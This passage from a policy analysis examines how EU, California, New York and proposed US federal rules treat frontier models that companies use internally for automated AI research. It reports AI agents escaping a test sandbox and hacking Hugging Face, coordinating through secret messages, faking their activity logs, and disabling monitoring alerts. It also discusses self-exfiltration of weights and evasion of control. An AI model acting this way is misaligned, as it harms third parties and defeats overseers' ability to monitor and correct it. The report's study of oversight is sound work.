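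The chapter is stronger on disclosure. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. It also covers discoveries that change the wider risk, such as a much more efficient architecture. An internal research model could therefore appear in the report on a public model it is helping to improve, even if the Act does not cover the internal model. But the AI Office might learn little about the internal model, because the company need only give a "high-level description" of its plans. Kwon and Casper point out that the main document for systems that remain internal is the company's general safety framework.

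### Updates and incident reports

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. Examples include further training, new tools, more inference compute, a change in how the company uses the model, and a near miss. Companies must also update the reports for the most capable models on the market at least every six months. They can skip a six-month update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Companies must get each update to the AI Office within five business days of its approval.

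The rules are weaker for internal changes. A company that changes a model must finish the assessment before releasing the new version, but if the change is only for its own researchers, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report. The six-month limit applies only to models on the market.

Two other rules partly make up for this. Signatories must run lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a certain amount of compute or a new level of access. They must also review their safety framework every year, or earlier if a change in how they develop models could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Handing most of the research to AI agents would certainly change how a company develops models, but it would require an early review only if the company foresaw that it could make the risks unacceptable.

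Companies must report serious incidents within fixed periods, which start on the day the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the incident.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
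| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Failures in automated research would most often fall under cybersecurity, if they fell under any of the listed harms. A model that escaped with its own weights would clearly count. But an agent that spoiled a safety test, or hid a flaw in its successor's training data, might cause none of these harms. The company could treat this as a near miss, which may require a new Model Report but has no reporting deadline of its own. This is a significant gap for self-accelerating development, because such a flaw could cause damage several models later.

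### Whether the Commission could stop internal work

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists its powers, and *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine. The Commission's *Article 93* page gives the conditions for corrective measures.

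| Power | What the Commission can do | Effect on internal training or use |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Ask for documents and information | Could reveal internal research but not stop it |
| Evaluation | Obtain access to a model and test it | Could reveal dangerous capabilities but not stop the work |
| Mitigation measures | Request safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the Union | Might limit internal use, though nobody has tested this |
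| Market measures | Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No direct effect on the company's own copy |
| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Financial pressure only |

The market measures would do little here, although they sound the most drastic. A recall takes a model back from its users, and an internal research model has no outside users. Losing access to the European market would not matter to a company that never meant to sell the model.

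Mitigation measures are more promising because Article 93 does not limit them to a model's availability on the market. The Commission could perhaps ask a company to reduce its agents' access to research infrastructure, or to have a person approve each training run. "Mitigation" probably does not extend to stopping a training run altogether. The Commission would first need to evaluate the model and find a serious concern. The company would reply that Article 2(8) exempts its work on models that are not yet in use.

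It is also unclear when the Commission can evaluate a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission's own list includes access for evaluations but does not specify when they can take place. A company that argued that the rules do not cover an unreleased model could refuse access to it and leave the courts to decide.

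The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with turnover below €500 million, including a laboratory that sold very little, the maximum would be €15 million. The four-week reinforcement learning run described earlier, on 50,000 chips, would take 33.6 million chip-hours. At an illustrative €2 per chip-hour, it would cost about €67 million, more than four times the €15 million maximum.

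The Commission's best leverage over internal research is probably indirect. A company that sells public models in Europe has reason to cooperate on its internal ones, even where the legal duty is uncertain. The Commission would not have this leverage over a company with no European business.

### The Digital Omnibus and enforcement so far

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, does not appear to have changed this position much. The opening reasons in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) concern high-risk systems, smaller companies, AI literacy and a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, not the safety duties for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published before lawmakers agreed the final text, also concluded that the delay for high-risk systems would not directly affect the AI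 Office's powers over models. Those powers took effect on the original date. Pistillo's study is from May 2026, before the Omnibus, so its article-by-article analysis needs checking against the amended Act.

The AI Office has begun enforcement, but so far only by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Before that, the Office had spent a year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which it still prefers as a first step. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reported that over 30 companies received them and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among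 them.

The requests came a few weeks after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. As of early December, there were no public reports of a fine, restriction or recall under these powers.

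Uuk also reported that on 16 November the AI Office gave the Act's advisory forum a review of technological developments that included AI R&D automation. The office has limited capacity to follow the subject closely. Soares reported in July that it had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 200 people for implementing the Act, including 100 in the safety unit. They had also warned that nobody at the office had the job of tracking frontier AI development, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

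## California and New York: reporting on models used inside the company

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, expressly covers models used inside the company, so a developer there does not have to work out whether running its own research agents counts as placing a model on the market. The law requires large frontier developers to plan for the risks of models they use in-house and to report on those risks to the state. It does not limit how fast a company automates its research or require the company to get approval before starting. A similar law will apply in New York from 1 January 2027.

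### What SB 53 requires for an internal model

California's statute requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, most of which apply to any frontier model. These include how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Two subjects deal with internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

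The oversight provision suits automated AI research well because an agent that edits training code may have the access it would need to switch off a monitor or alter a log. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked the provision to growing concern about advanced systems evading the controls meant to govern them.

SB 53 sets no standard for how good any of this must be. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could describe a weak process and still comply. But it must also follow its framework, so any promise in it is binding. If the framework requires a safety team to approve an agent before the agent can launch training runs, skipping the approval breaks the law. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. They can also weaken a framework later, as long as they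 publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Each company will also have to decide what "extensively" means, since the word is undefined. For automated AI research, the best test is probably access to infrastructure, since one agent that can launch training runs may matter more than a thousand employees with a chatbot. Timing is harder to settle because, as Kwon and Casper point out, an internal model can go from an experiment to something the company relies on without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

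The table shows how the law applies to a frontier model that never leaves the company.

| Duty in SB 53 | Does it apply to a model used only internally? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | The public, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
| Review before "extensive" internal use | Yes, in the way the framework describes | Nobody outside the company |
| Transparency report | No, only when a third party gets the model | The public |
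| Summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

### The confidential summaries

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The company can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

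The word "any" is a weakness, because a company that has made no assessment arguably has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this kind of duty can encourage companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat by requiring a company to describe in its framework how it assesses internal risk, and to follow that description. But the company still decides how often and how deeply to assess.

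The summaries may not reach much of the government either. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries of internal use. The office's annual report to the legislature covers only incidents. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions like these confusing, because surprising developments in AI research are among the things other parts of government most need to hear about.

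Nobody routinely checks what the companies write. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far that looks right. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

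Outsiders have had some success comparing published promises with released models. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Both allegations concern models that OpenAI had released. An outside group would struggle to make the same complaint about a research agent it has never seen.

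### Whether faster research is a catastrophic risk

The summaries and most of the framework concern only "catastrophic risk", so a great deal depends on how SB 53 defines it. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must arise from "a single incident". In that incident, a frontier model must be doing one of three things:

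1. giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

This list does not include a sharp acceleration of research, and neither do the EU code's four named risks. If the company's staff stay firmly in control, the speed-up does not count as a catastrophic risk, however important it may be. Some harms that people fear from acceleration could never qualify, because they would build up gradually. For example, one company might gain an overwhelming lead, or governments might have too little time to respond to new capabilities.

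As in the EU, acceleration can still count indirectly if it makes one of the listed harms more likely. A company might foresee that faster research will leave it less time to test each new model, making it more likely that one will escape its control. The wording is fairly broad, since it covers the *use* of a frontier model and does not require the model in the incident to be the same one. If research agent A helps to build model B, and B causes a disaster, the company's use of A could have materially contributed. No court has tested this reading. The difficulty is foreseeability, since the company would have to anticipate B's behaviour while assessing A. If there were several generations between the two models, it could reasonably say that it had not foreseen what B would do.

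In practice, a quarterly summary will mention acceleration only if the company connects it to a listed harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, includes recursive self-improvement among the problems that California still has to address. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a commentary from early 2026, observed that no specific legal constraints applied to what companies did with systems produced by recursive self-improvement, but it opposed new standards for the time being because it doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

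### Whistleblowers and penalties

Since the state has no inspectors inside these companies, employees may be its best source of information. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

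However, few people qualify, because a covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who runs research agents and notices that they have disabled a monitor may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, though it may not help someone worried about work that is dangerous but legal.

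The whistleblower rules are broader than the rest of SB 53 in one respect. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers any *foundation model*, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from even a small research model below the compute threshold.

A large developer that violates SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a September analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). A developer counts as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is at most about 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty section does not cover them, so SB 53 sets no penalty if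 they fail to report.

SB 53 also gives no one the power to stop a training run or take an internal model out of use. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 kept the audits but required only disclosure about shutdown. The final law does not require audits.

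### How New York's law differs

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. The frameworks and the definition of catastrophic risk are the same in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so New York's law will not list acceleration as a risk either. The table shows the differences that matter for internal models.

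| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or a schedule that the company and the regulator agree |
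| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services, without general rulemaking power | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with broad rulemaking power |
| Disclosure statement | None | Large developers file one and renew it every two years |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None |

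New York's broader rulemaking power is the most important difference. Its office could define "extensively," for example, or set minimum contents for the internal-use summaries. California's office can make regulations only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of its own. New York's regulator also has nearly a decade of experience with cybersecurity rules, and large developers will have to fund the new office. It is unclear whether the office will use its powers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine already suggests that companies consider negotiating less frequent summaries, and federal efforts to override state AI laws could interfere with the office's work.

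### The July 2026 attack

An attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the first major test of these rules. OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Without being told to, the agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them with the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

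METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI gave the researchers only 18 days of activity to study, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

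The attack happened while the agents were taking a test, not doing automated AI research, but the conditions were similar to those in which research agents work. The models were unreleased, had fewer safeguards than public versions, and ran on the company's own infrastructure.

### *People v. OpenAI*

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It describes other attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

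According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state would have to prove all of these allegations.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

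The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The caption cites only California's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. The state could still invoke SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, including breaches of other statutes. Two of the allegations resemble SB 53 violations. A company violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the state would have to show that the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of that framework, or that its allegedly misleading statements were about catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

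The older laws also provide stronger remedies. If all 80 losses of control had been reportable incidents that OpenAI failed to report, the penalties under SB 53 would total at most about $80 million, and OpenAI could carry on as before. The state is asking a judge, under the older laws it has cited, to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Such an order could restrict the testing of unreleased models, which no agency can do under SB 53. SB 53 does not prevent this, because its duties are expressly in addition to those under other laws.

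Self-accelerating development is only a small part of the complaint. The state cites the industry's pursuit of recursive self-improvement as one reason safeguards are essential, but does not treat the pursuit itself as unlawful.

### Whether the attack was reportable

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", and it lists four kinds. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with the list and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. They note that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically, so the result should be the same in each state.

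This category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, "that results in death or bodily injury". Nobody has reported an injury, so it does not apply, regardless of what the agents accessed.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** The agents' behaviour fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far below $1 billion, and there were no known casualties.

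**"Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".** OpenAI clearly lost control, but again no one was injured. The injury requirement would also exclude most of the 80 incidents in the complaint, unless someone was hurt.

**Deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring.** This is the only category that does not require actual harm. An incident qualifies only if the model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

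Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, METR and Redwood reported the faked logs. An agent that falsifies its own log is deceiving whoever relies on that log to monitor it, so the deception condition is probably met.

Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED read the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment and never planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, in which "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a hacking test is not designed to bring that out. If the exception covered such tests anyway, a company could avoid reporting almost anything that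 happened during a test.

The remaining condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. The financial harm was limited, and the attack was far from one that kills 50 people. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences to some degree. But hundreds of agents joined an unrequested attack on an outside company, and agents concealed part of what they were doing, which seems much more alarming than an ordinary gain in capability. The statute does not specify a baseline for the increase, so both positions are defensible.

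The state took the narrower view. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the office had reached that view without the public evidence of faked logs. In September, the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A cautious company would probably have filed a report anyway, because reports are short and confidential.

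A less famous episode may come closer to meeting the definition. According to Boone's description of the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, and disabling a monitor clearly subverts it. The remaining questions would be whether the agents used deception and whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Such failures are also the most relevant to automated AI research, where a company relies on monitoring to know what thousands of agents are doing to its next model.

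### What a report would tell the state

California would learn little even from a reportable incident. The form must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand logs or inspect systems. The public would see only anonymised, aggregated information in annual reports, due from 1 January 2027. New York's 72-hour deadline would produce faster reports, but on the same narrow set of events.

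Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would need to know about the July attack: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. They propose a wider duty to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, whether or not anyone is harmed. They would also give regulators powers to investigate and more information about unreleased models. Because reports of minor failures could overwhelm a small state office, they would let companies submit most reports periodically and in aggregate, and require quick notice only for the most serious events.

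OpenAI also says it wants a stronger law. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A wider reporting duty in California would need new legislation. New York may be able to act sooner, since MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the state's new office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

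## United States federal government: voluntary testing and proposed laws

No US federal law requires frontier developers to assess, report or limit their automated AI research. General federal laws still apply to AI companies. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about its safeguards, and breaking into someone else's computers is a federal crime. But the computer crime law mostly punishes intentional access, and intent would be hard to prove against a company whose agents attacked another firm without instructions. The government's only testing scheme for frontier models is voluntary, and Congress has passed none of the bills that would impose binding duties.

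### Voluntary testing before release

President Donald Trump set up the testing scheme in an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order focuses on hacking. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary on federal AI legislation, the administration had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months. That changed after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

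*White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains how the order's voluntary testing works. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government invites its developer to provide access for up to 30 days before release, and to help choose partners who will get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The developer can refuse, and the order prohibits any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, so the agencies can't make participation a condition of release.

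The administration finished the detailed testing framework in time for its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The White House did not publish the framework, although only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what happens if a model does badly, or work out which models qualify, as they could with a compute threshold if they had the figures.

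### Why the tests miss internal research models

The government's 30 days of access come just before a model's release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, starts using it for AI research in February and releases it in August. The government gets access in July at the earliest, when the company has already been using the model to help build its successor for five months. If the company doesn't release the model, the government never gets access.

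If a company used a model internally for two months before releasing it, about the average lead METR estimated, the government would miss at least the first month of that use.

The focus on hacking is a smaller problem. A model that codes well enough to do AI research is probably also good at finding security flaws, so the benchmarks may well identify most general research agents. However, a test of hacking skill would not show how much research a company has automated, what its agents can access or whether anyone is monitoring them. To learn that, the government would need information about the company's operations from the time staff start relying on the model.

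### The order against state AI laws

In an earlier executive order, dated 11 December 2025, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Secretary of Commerce to list the ones that were too burdensome. States with listed laws risked losing some federal broadband funding. The order also called for legislation that would override many state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

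A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and this order has had little visible effect on frontier safety rules. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later, and New York and Illinois went ahead with similar laws in 2026. The order's main goal now depends on Congress, where almost every frontier AI proposal has led to an argument about state law.

### The federal proposals compared

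There are five main proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

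Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill, whose terms Reuters reported in September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

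| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | System above 10^26 FLOP | "Large" developers: revenue above $500 million | Model above 10^26 operations, with extra duties based on revenue and AI spending | Frontier AI | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
| Internal use | Developer must hand over material on request | Safety framework must cover it | Frameworks, quarterly summaries, outside checks and stop orders all cover it | Not mentioned in the sponsors' announcement | Reported terms concern releases |
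| Outside verification | Testing by the Energy Department | Audits and independent verification | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | An outside check on companies' work | Negotiators disagree about who should run the tests |
| Incidents | Information on request | Framework must cover the response | Report within 72 hours | Mandatory reporting | No reported terms |
| Power to correct or stop | Ban on releasing a system that does not comply | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, release or internal use | Emergency authority to stop dangerous models | Government could block a release |
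| State law | No express override | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | States can go further | Overrides state laws |

The AI Risk Evaluation Act is the closest to a licensing system, and Biometric Update describes its procedure as pre-market approval. The bill's ban on unapproved models would not cover internal use, so a company could keep using one for its own research. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

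The Senate draft may have the same gap, because blocking a model's release would not stop a company from using it internally. The draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Their announcement does not specify whether this power would cover a model that its developer never releases. That is the most important thing to check in the draft text, which the sponsors released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

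### How the FRONTIER Act treats internal use

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules for internal models. Like California's law, it would require large developers to publish a safety framework and send quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. It differs from California's law in two useful ways. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally at all, which avoids the question of what counts as "extensive" use. A company that wants to report less often would also need the agreement of a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

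The bill's outside checks are much stronger than California's. Every large developer would need a yearly independent audit of whether it follows its own framework, and the auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records. A "very large" developer would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill expressly applies this verification to internal use.

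Verifiers would report at least every six months, or more often if they thought the risks required it. If a verifier concluded that new capabilities or changes to a model had invalidated a favourable finding, it would have seven days to send a new report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a significant change to a company's "model, system, or operations". That wording could cover a company that hands most of its research to agents, even if its model has not changed. Of all the federal proposals, this one comes closest to solving the problem of outdated assessments.

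However, the verifiers would judge safeguards acceptable if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could count faster research as a benefit, so a model that greatly sped up the company's work might be allowed to carry more risk. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments but would have to work within this definition of acceptable safeguards.

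The incident rules are also broader than California's. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives counts unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under these rules, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Many of the 80 losses of control in California's complaint would probably qualify too, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred.

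Each violation of these reporting duties would cost a company up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation. A company that withheld a required report for 100 days could owe $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

It is less clear that the government could run this system well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary, notes that the bill gives almost all the work to the new Under Secretary and never mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's existing group of AI testers. It calls that group under-resourced and expresses doubt that a new office would do better.

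### The power to stop development

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or internal use of a frontier model, as well as its release. Neither California nor New York has given any agency this power. The Secretary could use the power only if the work presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one. A verifier who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

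An order would go through the following steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. If the Secretary makes a full written finding, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding based on current facts.

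Courts could hear only constitutional claims against an order before it became final, so the government could stop a company's work for up to 45 days without a judge considering whether the danger was real. The Secretary would have to state what the company could do to get the order lifted, and lift it once the danger had passed. A company that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

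The drafters anticipated that a company might try to evade an order by building another model. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, weights or internal representations. This would cover most distilled models, but might not cover a successor if the suspended model wrote its training code and its training data came from elsewhere. The Secretary could also name that successor in the order, but would have to know it existed.

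The bill would both expand and limit federal power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency procedure as the only way any federal actor, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Whether the bills mention automated research

The FRONTIER Act does not mention automated AI research. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with a few changes such as adding cyber weapons, so faster research would not count as a catastrophic risk on its own.

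The emergency power is even harder to apply to acceleration, because the risk must also be imminent. The Secretary could act if research agents were disabling their monitors and a disaster seemed close. An order would be much harder to justify if the concern were that each new model was arriving before anyone had properly tested the last one. That danger would be spread over several generations of models, so the Secretary would struggle to identify the single incident that the definition requires.

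The AI Risk Evaluation Act defines "artificial superintelligence" partly by a system's potential to modify or enhance its own functions independently. This definition describes a possible future system and does not require anyone to report how much research AI does now. The Great American AI Act draft treats internal use much as California does, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Neither the SAFE AI Act's announcement nor the reported terms of the Senate draft mention automated research.

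### One national standard or stronger state rules

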